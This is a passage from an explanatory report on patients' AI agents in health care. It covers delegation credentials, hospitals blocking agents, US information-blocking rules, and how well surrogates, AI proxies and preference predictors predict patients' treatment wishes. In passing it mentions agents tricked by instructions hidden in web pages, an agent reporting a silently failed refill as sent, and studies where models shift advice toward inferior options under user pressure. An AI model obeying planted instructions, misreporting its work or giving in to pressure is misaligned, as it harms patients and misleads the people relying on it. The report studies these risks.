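South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for anyone dealing with an AI agent to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the particular action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for granting permissions and logging in. People already use OAuth when they let a new app see their calendar without giving it their password.

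For Ruth, it could work like this:

1. Ruth proves who she is to a service that the clinic trusts, such as its own portal.
2. The deployer gives her AI agent an identifier of its own, with information about what the software is and what it cannot do.
3. Ruth approves a credential that links the two identities and lists what the AI agent may do. For example, it may read her cardiology notes and book visits with two named doctors until March 31. A cryptographic signature makes any later change to the wording detectable.
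4. When the AI agent contacts the clinic, the clinic's computer checks the signature and the date, then compares the request with the list. It accepts a booking with one of the two doctors and rejects a request for psychiatric notes.
5. The clinic records the action as the AI agent's, on Ruth's behalf.

South and colleagues allow the credential to rest on as little as an email account. That is enough for restaurant reservations but too weak for medical records, because anyone who broke into Ruth's email could appoint an AI agent in her name. But stronger identity checks add to the burden that Valdes describes. She wants "one universal modern identity" that would let a patient prove who she is once and have every provider accept it. This would help AI agents as much as patients, though a thief who stole a patient's identity would get into her records at every provider.

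The information about the software in the second step matters because it can disclose what the software cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that helps a physician with diagnoses but can only process text. It logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent cannot use a specialist's video assessment, so it adds a standard caveat that some information was not used, but nobody notices the caveat. If the credential had disclosed the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

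Ruth's credential had an expiry date because of her delirium. OpenID Connect already requires one on its identity tokens, but these tokens are often short-lived and software renews them automatically. In health care, the grant of authority itself should expire unless the patient renews it, so that an AI agent eventually stops if its user loses capacity and nobody notices. Three months seems reasonable for booking appointments, and a week might be enough for a one-time transfer of records.

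Each side has to verify the other. South and colleagues describe a hospital's AI agent and an insurer's working on a claim, where an impostor posing as the hospital could submit fraudulent bills. Ruth's AI agent faces a similar danger when it answers a call that seems to come from her clinic, so it should check the caller's credential before giving out her insurance number.

Even a perfect credential shows a hospital only that someone in control of Ruth's account approved the list of permissions. That could be Ruth, or a nephew holding her phone. A witnessed paper form is slightly better evidence of who gave approval, since two people had to be in touch with each other. The credential also doesn't show that Ruth understood what she approved. And an AI agent with a genuine credential can still be tricked, for instance by instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A narrow list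 of permissions doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage.

Zocdoc's registration and consent rules, which Hughes reported, are a partial version of this scheme. Registration identifies the software. A signed credential would also let a clinic verify the patient's consent without taking the word of the AI agent or Zocdoc.

### The case against blocking an authorized AI agent

If a clinic can verify all this, it is less clear why it should be free to turn the AI agent away. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that it ordinarily should not be. Kolt, whose work on agency law was discussed earlier, is a co-author. Ruth is entitled to see her records and book visits. By the paper's reasoning, people can ordinarily exercise an entitlement through someone they have authorized, and that delegate claims no new right. Ruth's AI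 agent is only the means by which she acts, so a clinic that blocks it is preventing her from exercising her own entitlement.

The step about delegation is the weakest, because some entitlements are personal. Ruth can't have someone else vote for her or understand the risks of surgery for her. But relatives have long collected patients' records and made their bookings. A better objection is that software can use an entitlement in ways no person could. An AI agent that checks for cancelled appointments every ten seconds will beat every patient who telephones, and if a thousand agents do this, people without one will wait longer. Pattison and colleagues propose a strong presumption against blocking AI agents, but they allow for this objection by letting a service restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, if it uses the least restrictive means available.

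General US law gives website owners much more freedom than that. They can forbid automated access in their terms of service and sue those who get around their technical barriers. When Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped in customers' accounts, the federal trial court granted a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues see an emerging standard in that case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which would require permission from both the user and the platform. If other courts adopt it, Ruth's consent alone would not make her AI agent's login lawful when the portal's terms forbid it, which gives a deployer another reason not to rely on her password.

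### What the information-blocking rules cover

Medical records are an exception to this freedom because federal rules forbid "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The rules apply to health-care providers, developers of certified record software and the networks that exchange records.

The information-blocking rules already apply to AI agents to some extent. In a question-and-answer page added in December 2025, ONC said that interfering with automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could count as information blocking, because the definition is not tied to any particular means of access. The same month, it proposed to write this into the regulations. The new wording would have stated that "access" and "use" include automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous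 AI systems", as quoted in Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

ONC put off the information-blocking changes when it issued the final rule on October 26, 2026, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, said it appreciated that the agency had taken its concerns seriously and allowed more time. A separate planned rule would also revise what providers must do, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*.

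The delay leaves the older definition in place, along with ONC's reading of it. A hospital's lawyer might argue that ONC would not have proposed new wording if the old wording already covered AI agents, but this argument isn't very strong because ONC presented the change as one of emphasis. A greater weakness of ONC's reading is that the answer says only that blocking "could" break the rules, and guidance of this kind does not bind a court.

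Hospitals have more room than software companies to restrict access to records. A developer of certified software breaks the rules if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information blocking*, a provider breaks them only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable. So a hospital that blocks AI agents because it sincerely but wrongly thinks they are all dangerous may not be breaking the rules. The rules also have exceptions, including one for security measures that are tailored to specific risks and applied consistently.

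The rules also cover information, not services, so they give the least protection to booking appointments, the task patients most use AI agents for. Ruth's test results are electronic health information, but a list of free appointments on Thursday isn't information about any patient. A clinic that lets her AI agent read her results but refuses to let it book has therefore probably not blocked information.

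### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals answer that they will be blamed if an impostor gets in. A hospital that releases records to a criminal's software must report the breach and compensate patients, while the deployer may be a start-up that no longer exists. In October, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Health care's emerging risk* that unauthorized AI agents will force hospitals to rethink security to avoid exposing personal information. Fraud is a related worry, since someone with a stolen identity could use an AI agent to collect prescriptions from many clinics before any of them noticed.

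These concerns are serious, but they mostly support checking AI agents rather than excluding them. Blocking them also creates security risks. If a hospital refuses every AI agent that identifies itself, patients who want one will go back to sharing passwords. Pattison and colleagues describe how AI agents can already operate a browser in which the user has logged in. The agents that identify themselves will then be the easiest to block, and the hospital will have about as many agents in its portal as before but know less about them.

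The reply is strongest where a valid credential doesn't help, as when an attacker has taken over an authorized AI agent. A hospital then needs the power to act within minutes. It should be able to suspend one AI agent on evidence of misuse, or all the AI agents of a deployer that has been hacked. It could also limit how often any AI agent may ask for appointments, and keep some appointments for people who telephone. The hospital can do all this without treating Ruth's AI agent as an intruder because it is software.

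Hospitals could admit patients' AI agents that carry a credential, a third option besides the two that Bruce reported, which were blocking the agents and building their own. A hospital could first let these agents read records, which the law already pushes it to allow, and later let them make bookings. Small clinics could not build the credential checks themselves, so their record-software vendors would have to supply them.

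A hospital that blocks a patient's AI agent should say so. Pattison and colleagues complain that websites often secretly block or degrade AI agents' access, and they want services to disclose how they treat AI agents. In health care, a silent block can injure a patient. If the portal drops a refill request without an error message, Ruth's AI agent may report that it sent the request, and she won't learn that it failed until she runs out of pills. The clinic's system should return a plain refusal with a telephone number, and the AI agent should pass both on to her the same day.

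## How often surrogates and AI systems misjudge what patients want

A clinic can check Daniel's form and the AI agent's credential, but neither shows whether he or the software can predict what Ruth would want. She left the treatment lines on her form blank, so if she loses capacity again, Daniel may have to work out whether she would accept a ventilator. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well relatives do this, and have only recently begun to test AI systems.

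### How accurate relatives are

In most of the studies, researchers describe an imagined illness to a patient who has capacity and ask which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

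Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 systematic review. The review pooled 16 studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time.

The two most popular remedies did not seem to make surrogates more accurate. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the relatives who would have served by default under state law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates. Ruth may have good reasons for naming Daniel, such as trusting him, but this evidence does not suggest that naming him makes him a better judge of her wishes.

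Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a simple rule, based on opinion surveys, that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than the 68 percent, probably because these were easier cases about familiar matters such as comas and resuscitation.

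The rule's accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because many scenarios gave no numerical odds and the researchers had to treat phrases like "unlikely" as predicting refusal. Even so, people who had known the patient for years were not measurably more accurate than this rule, which was based on opinion polling.

### What newer studies add

Typical accuracy has changed little since then. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with about half of the results between 64 and 75 percent. The highest result, 100 percent, came from eight surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. In the same experiment, which had just 14 patient-surrogate pairs, 33 percent of the surrogates who had only heard the disease described predicted correctly.

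The evidence on whether discussion improves surrogates' predictions has become more mixed. Five of the articles in the dementia review linked planning or conversation with better predictions. In a study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. But two analyses of 2,750 pairs found no gain in accuracy. In one of them, patients' discussions made surrogates less uncertain but didn't make them less likely to be wrong.

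The larger analyses are better evidence about ordinary family conversation. Couples who talk about dying may also understand each other better in general, which would make talking look more useful than it is. Structured help is more promising. In an experiment with 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. Daniel probably learns little from hearing that his mother doesn't want "to be hooked up to machines," but he might learn more by listening while a nurse takes her through particular choices.

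Surrogates also tend to be too confident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27.3 percent were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation, and 41.8 percent misjudged whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. Still, people who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes predicted those wishes more accurately.

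One reason for the errors is that people find it hard to keep their own views out of the decision. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates meant to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) similarly reports that surrogates' own assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect what they recommended. Daniel could make this mistake even while trying to do what Ruth would want.

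### Why percentage agreement misleads

In the Swiss survey, 94.6 percent of people said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had no real hope of regaining capacity. Their partners predicted their answers correctly 81.3 percent of the time, while guessing "refuse" for everyone would have been right 94.6 percent of the time. Part of the gap arises because partners could answer that they had no idea, but even those who made a guess were right only about 91 percent of the time.

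A high percentage of agreement can therefore occur just because most patients want the same thing. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, show how large the correction can be. They interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department about an imagined stroke. The first scenario offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. The pairs' answers fell into four groups:

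- In 95.5 percent of pairs, the patient wanted the drug and the surrogate predicted this.
- In 2 percent, the patient wanted the drug but the surrogate predicted refusal.
- In 2 percent, the patient would have refused but the surrogate predicted acceptance.
- In 0.5 percent, the patient would have refused and the surrogate predicted this.

Agreement was therefore 95.5 + 0.5 = 96 percent. But 97.5 percent of patients said yes, and so did 97.5 percent of surrogates. If the surrogates' answers had been shuffled at random among the patients, the expected agreement would have been:

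0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951

Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) = about 0.18

In plain numbers, five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates identified one of them.

The same check works for the other scenarios, which involved a procedure to remove the clot, a standard clinical trial, and an adaptive trial that assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The last two columns of the table below come from the paper's counts.

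| Choice | Agreement | Kappa | Score from guessing the majority's answer | Patients in the minority whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or standard trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% | 41 of 84 |

Guessing the majority's answer would have beaten the surrogates every time. This requires knowing what most people want, which surveys can show for common treatments but not for unusual ones. In the adaptive trial, where patients were most divided, surrogates did about as well as a coin toss but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

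Kappa can also mislead. Bryant and colleagues warn of the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite very high agreement because nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that puts chance agreement in the first scenario at about 5 percent instead of 95 and gives a score of 0.96. The kappa of 0.18 would also have risen to about 0.35 if surrogates had identified just one more of the five refusals.

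The right measure depends on the question. The 96 percent figure suits a hospital that wants to know how often this kind of patient would get the treatment they wanted. Ruth wants to know whether Daniel would notice if she were one of the few who would refuse. For her question, the count of one in five is more informative than either statistic, although five patients are too few to give a reliable rate.

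### What the studies leave out

These figures concern imagined illnesses, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates do worse, since they have to take in medical facts while frightened and grieving. Real surrogates can also question the doctors and consult other relatives, which might help, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

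More than 90 percent of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. We can infer little from the results about whether Daniel would choose the right heart drug for Ruth, or whether an AI agent would choose a cardiologist she liked. The results also don't cover mistakes in carrying out a task, such as booking the wrong clinic.

Patients' wishes change as well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites some research in which only 70 percent of end-of-life preferences stayed stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, suggests that the share may be even lower for people who are already seriously ill. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference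 at least once.

Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found patients' preferences more stable because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their minds rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions. Many of these shifts seemed to result from changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis.

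The review probably overstates how changeable patients are. It counts a patient's preferences as unstable even if the patient wavered once and then returned to their first answer, and it uses the highest figure when a study gives several. Asking more often also gives more chances to record a careless answer. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that most of the wider research concerns white people living at home in North America or Europe.

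Still, changing preferences limit how accurate any surrogate can be. If Ruth would refuse a ventilator in March and accept one in June, a surrogate who correctly predicts her March answer will be wrong in June. A fair study would repeat its questions later and report how often patients give the same answers. An AI agent that stores Ruth's wishes should also record when she expressed them and how ill she was at the time, so that Daniel can judge whether they still apply.

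### How well AI systems predict patients' choices

The highest AI figure, 86.7 percent agreement, comes from ACPAgent, the prototype proxy that Sim and colleagues tested with 15 people and five imagined stages of illness. Participants accepted its recommendation in 65 of 75 decisions, but they gave their answer after reading the recommendation and the reasons for it. In nine of those 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite beforehand. The prototype matched the choices people made on their own in 56 of 75 decisions, or 75 percent.

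Based on the choices listed in the paper, guessing the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75, three fewer than the prototype matched. That difference is too small to show that the prototype had learned anything about the individuals who trained it.

Some of the nine people who changed their minds may have had good reasons, since the prototype's explanation might have raised something they had overlooked. But a proxy acts for someone who can no longer argue, so its accuracy cannot depend on persuading the patient. Kenny Choo, whose team built ACPAgent, similarly cautions in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating 86.7 percent as a measure of success, because people may go along with a system out of politeness or trust in machines, or because the model is agreeable.

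Another approach is a preference predictor, a statistical or AI tool that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. The survey-based rule was a very simple predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first proof of concept for a predictor trained by machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor's best average accuracy was 70.6 percent, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

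Earp and colleagues want to go further by training a language model on information from or about the individual patient, such as the patient's own writing. They are developing a detailed prototype but have not finished or formally tested it. They are encouraged by a study in which a model given people's interviews predicted their general attitudes almost as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But attitudes to politics or work may be easier to predict than a decision the person has never faced, such as whether to use a ventilator.

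### How language models respond to what patients say

Ruth can tell an AI system what matters to her, which she can't do with a predictor that uses only her age and sex. This helps only if the system acts on what she says. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four language models do this: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

Each model received two medical cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Basu presented the cases with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements about the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models recommended treatment and scored how aggressive their recommendation was from 1 to 5. Basu then measured how far each score moved from the model's score without a stated preference, as a share of the largest possible change, four points.

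The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their average shift was only 0.13 to 0.27 of the maximum, or about half a point to one point. When the statement implied a direction, the models moved that way in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. One model was also told to list the patient's values before reasoning, but this did not make it more responsive.

In this test, the choice of model affected the recommendation more than the patient's statement typically did. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2. Ruth would not see that difference, because she uses only one AI agent and its deployer chose the model.

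A small shift in advice can be appropriate, since someone with dangerous chest pain may need the same tests whatever they think about natural remedies. The experiment was also small, with 104 trials, and the models scored their own recommendations. The companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently. But the result is a good reason to distrust a reply that begins by repeating the patient's values, since every model did this whether or not its advice changed much.

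*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) reports the opposite fault. It tested how often models changed their advice over five turns of conversation. They changed it in 14.5 percent of cases when the patient was neutral and in 45.3 percent when the patient favored an inferior option. The rates were almost the same when a caregiver was speaking, at 15.2 and 44.7 percent.

These two results are compatible because in the first test a model had to work out what a general value implied for treatment, while in the second someone was pressing for a particular option. A model could be slow to apply Ruth's wish to stay at home and still give in quickly when Daniel keeps asking for another operation. Surrogate law puts Ruth's known wishes ahead of Daniel's preferences, but the models gave in to caregivers about as readily as to patients.

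### Errors that fall on particular groups

Average accuracy can obscure which patients a rule misjudges. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 percent of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts refusal would be 75 percent accurate, but it would misjudge everyone else. If many of those people belong to one religious or ethnic group, the rule will repeatedly misjudge members of that group.

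Training a predictor on more data would not necessarily solve this. Ahmad (2025) explains in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. The difference reflects partly what patients want and partly mistrust of hospitals. A model trained on the orders cannot separate these two causes, and forcing it to recommend such orders at equal rates across groups could override real differences in what people want.

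Medical records can be poor evidence of patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2 percent of the time. A predictor could reproduce those orders perfectly and still be wrong about most of the patients. Ahmad also argues that developers should penalize a mistaken do-not-resuscitate recommendation more heavily than the opposite error, because doctors and relatives can still review a decision to treat.

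*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of bias, though it used an older model, GPT-4o. In July 2024, the researchers gave the model 100 provocative questions, many with a prejudiced premise, such as the idea that Black patients need less pain relief. They also tested 84 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians rated the answers. Their pooled ratings showed a bias rate of 33 percent for the questions and 26 percent for the paired cases.

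The physicians often disagreed about what counted as bias. At least one of them saw it in 57 percent of the paired cases, but a majority did so in only 15 percent. The researchers also wrote the questions to provoke bad answers, and they tested general advice rather than predictions about individuals. Developers therefore have reason to test current models for bias, but the study does not estimate how often patients will encounter it.

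Human errors can also differ by group. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 64 patient-surrogate pairs in which Black surrogates who had done little planning with the patient tended to underestimate how much treatment the patient wanted, while white surrogates tended to overestimate it. More planning improved accuracy for all races. Studies that compare an AI system with relatives should therefore report the errors of both by group.

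### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparison so far is between surrogates and the survey-based rule, because both faced the same scenarios and neither had seen the patients' answers. It supports the narrow conclusion that, for familiar decisions about life-saving treatment, relatives as a group predicted no better than a rule based on what most people want. A relative may still add something, since relatives and the rule may have been right about different patients.

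Comparing ACPAgent's 86.7 percent with the 68 percent for surrogates would be unfair. ACPAgent's users trained it, corrected it and saw its reasoning before they judged it, while relatives had to predict answers they had not seen. The 75 percent figure removes the advantage of showing users the reasoning first, but it still comes from 15 people and different scenarios from those given to surrogates, and no relative predicted these people's answers.

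The machine-learning predictor's score of 70.6 percent doesn't establish that it is more accurate than surrogates, at 68 percent. The surrogate estimates come from other patients who answered other questions, and the choice of questions could easily produce a gap of two or three points. Its developers nonetheless described the predictor as on par with or better than typical estimates for surrogates. A direct test looks feasible, because the Swiss couples whom Meier and colleagues studied took part in the same survey that supplied the predictor's data. Researchers could train a predictor on everyone else and then see whether it or the partner predicted each person's answers more accurately.

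Basu's figures measure how far a recommendation moved, not whether it matched a patient's choice, so they are not comparable to any of these percentages. A recommendation could move a long way and still be one the patient would refuse.

For patients with nobody to appoint, AI should also be compared with the court-appointed guardians and hospital doctors who would otherwise decide, not with spouses. Physicians have been found to predict patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do, which suggests that AI may not need to be as accurate to match the alternative for these patients, though no study here has compared AI directly with guardians or doctors. Whether an accurate predictor should have any say in treatment is a separate question.

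Earp and colleagues describe a better test. Researchers would ask people with capacity what they would want in detailed scenarios, then have relatives and software predict their answers separately. Where possible, they would also study patients who were about to lose capacity, using only information from before that point, and ask those who recovered what they had wanted. Even this would not settle every case, because serious illness can change what a person wants.

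Ruth could try a small version of this at home by answering 20 questions about possible treatments and having Daniel and her AI agent each predict her answers without seeing them. Twenty questions are too few to show whether Daniel or the agent predicts better. But if both wrongly predict that she would accept a feeding tube, she can tell Daniel she wouldn't and write that on the form she left blank.

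## Whether accurate prediction should give an AI a say in treatment

Daniel may guess wrong about the treatment lines Ruth left blank, and so may her AI agent. Even if a company built software that guessed better than Daniel, Ruth's doctors would still have to decide how to use its answer. They could show it to Daniel, expect him to follow it unless he had a reason not to, or act on it themselves.

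### The order the law sets

Under Section 17 of the Uniform Act, appointed proxies and default surrogates must first follow any direction in the patient's advance directive, along with the patient's other goals, preferences and wishes, as far as they know these or can reasonably find them out. The Uniform Law Commission calls this substituted judgment in its comment.

A surrogate turns to the patient's best interests only when the patient has given no direction and their wishes can't be determined. Even then, the surrogate must give "primary consideration" to what the patient communicates at the time, in words or otherwise. For example, the drafters expect the surrogate to take into account signs of pain during a treatment. The surrogate also considers the patient's known values and the treatment's risks and benefits.

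Section 17 does not mention predictions, and it is unclear where they would fit. Supporters could argue that a predictor makes Ruth's wishes "reasonably ascertainable", so Daniel would have to consult it. The comment supports this argument, because a predictor estimates the decision she would have made. But statistics exist for almost every patient. If they counted as wishes, surrogates would hardly ever reach the best-interests step, and the priority that step gives to present expressions would have little effect. It makes more sense to require Daniel to look for things Ruth said, wrote or did, and to let him use a prediction to help interpret them.

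### Population and personalized predictors

The original proposal was for a population predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and ask which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter the patient's characteristics and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether such a tool was feasible.

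Critics objected that a prediction drawn from other people's answers does not respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a predictor for each patient. Developers would take an existing language model and train it further (fine-tune it) on the patient's emails, posts and medical records. They could train it more often on medical records than on shopping history to give the records more influence. Patients could also answer questionnaires or play games that make them choose between, say, a longer life and a more independent one.

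The personalized predictor would estimate the patient's treatment choice, how sure the patient was, and how much the patient would want relatives involved.

The proposal opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might estimate that most young women like her would refuse it, while a personalized one might find signs in her writing that she would want it. Under the Uniform Act, her husband would decide, because a spouse ranks above parents, but he would have to choose as she would have chosen, so either prediction would be relevant to his decision.

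### The argument for using a predictor

The main argument for predictors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen.
2. Surrogates often fail to do this.
3. A predictor would fail less often.
4. So a predictor should inform the choice, or make it.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that the first premise combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Someone who thinks a surrogate should do what is best for the patient, as English law requires, can accept that a predictor is accurate and still give its predictions less weight.

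There is also some doubt about what a surrogate should try to match. Suppose a patient badly wanted to live but always refused injections because she was terrified of needles. A prediction of her actual choice would be "refuse", while a prediction based on her deeper values would be "accept". In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues choose the deeper values. That is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Studies compare predictions with the choices people say they would make, so if this patient said she would refuse, a study would count "accept" as an error even though it matched her deeper values.

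People also misjudge how they will feel about a disability. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose posts suggest that they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find life better than they had expected. A more accurate predictor of the patient's views would reproduce this mistake more faithfully.

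The second premise is well supported for hypothetical illnesses, where surrogates wrongly predict about a third of patients' choices. Surrogates also suffer from having to choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a third of those deciding for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Most attempts to help surrogates have had disappointing results. In one trial, meetings led by palliative care staff did not reduce relatives' anxiety or depression and may have increased their symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

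Predictors might ease this distress, since uncertainty about the patient's wishes is one of its causes. But relief for relatives cannot be the only justification for a tool that affects the patient's treatment. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) therefore asks what else it would achieve for the patient. It would have to improve decisions, which depends on the third premise.

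Nobody has yet shown that a predictor would make fewer mistakes than surrogates do. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor would do much better than most surrogates if it could match the score of about 85 percent from an interview study they find encouraging. But that score is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, a model with that score would have predicted only 68 percent of answers correctly. That is about the average for surrogates, though they were tested on very different questions.

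Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the models in that study had the interview in their input when they answered. A model fine-tuned on the patient's writing would answer without that text, so Marchegiani expects it to be less accurate.

Still, the third premise could become true soon, so it would be unwise to rest the case against predictors on their present accuracy. If it does become true, a surrogate who wants to choose as the patient would have chosen has a good reason to look at the prediction. But to conclude that the predictor should make the choice, we would also need the premise that whoever predicts best should decide. The law has never chosen surrogates that way, and nobody tested how well Daniel could predict Ruth's choices before she named him.

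### Evidence of a wish and authority to decide

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock explain why prediction and authority differ. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* quotes their argument that an advance directive is more than good evidence of what a patient would choose. A directive is "performative", meaning that writing one is an act, like signing a contract. If software could predict with 99 percent accuracy that Ruth would leave her house to Daniel, the prediction wouldn't be a will.

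This is a good reason not to treat a prediction as Ruth's instruction. It is a weaker reason to prefer Daniel's guess, which is not her own act either. But she did appoint him, and his authority comes from that appointment, so he keeps it even if software predicts more accurately.

The authority of default surrogates is harder to explain this way, because the patient never appointed them. It comes from a list in the statute, which the drafters say they designed to approximate the likely wishes of as many people as possible. They cite research that most Americans choose close relatives, usually a spouse first and a child second. So the law already uses a prediction about the population to settle who decides for a particular patient. The objection that relying on statistics about other people can never respect an individual applies to this list too.

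The list does let patients override it, and a predictor would need the same safeguard. A patient can put someone else at the top just by saying so. Even a patient who lacks the capacity to write a directive can disqualify a relative by making clear that she doesn't want that person to decide. Ruth should be able to reject a predictor as easily, by telling a nurse that she doesn't want a computer guessing what she thinks.

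Prediction could also help patients give instructions of their own. Earp and colleagues report that two of their commentators suggested using a personalized predictor to draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity. If Ruth corrected and adopted the draft, its answers would be her own instructions. But she might accept whatever the software proposed, as some participants did when they changed their choices after reading the Singapore prototype's advice. Ruth should therefore answer the questions herself first, then use the software's answers to find the questions she needs to reconsider.

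Some critics would rather spend the money on ordinary advance directives, which one of them considers a simpler and more efficient tool. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. The two projects overlap, though, because questions that train a good predictor would also make a good planning conversation.

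### Whether a personalized predictor adds anything

Marchegiani argues that a personalized predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's emails, messages and records contain something relevant to the decision, the family and doctors should read it for themselves. Otherwise, the model will still produce an answer, but one based on patterns in its general training data.

In the first case, the predictor may also do harm by removing the context of what the patient wrote. Suppose Ruth once wrote to a friend, "If I ever end up on a machine, pull the plug." Daniel would want to know whether she wrote it last month or in 1998, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning mixes the sentence with thousands of others and loses that information.

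The danger in the second case is that nobody can tell the answer came from other people. Marchegiani imagines a model whose general training data links ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support, so it might predict refusal for a patient who does both. With a population predictor, everyone would know that the answer wasn't drawn from the patient. A personalized predictor might give the same sort of answer in the patient's own style, and a grieving family could easily take it for the patient's view.

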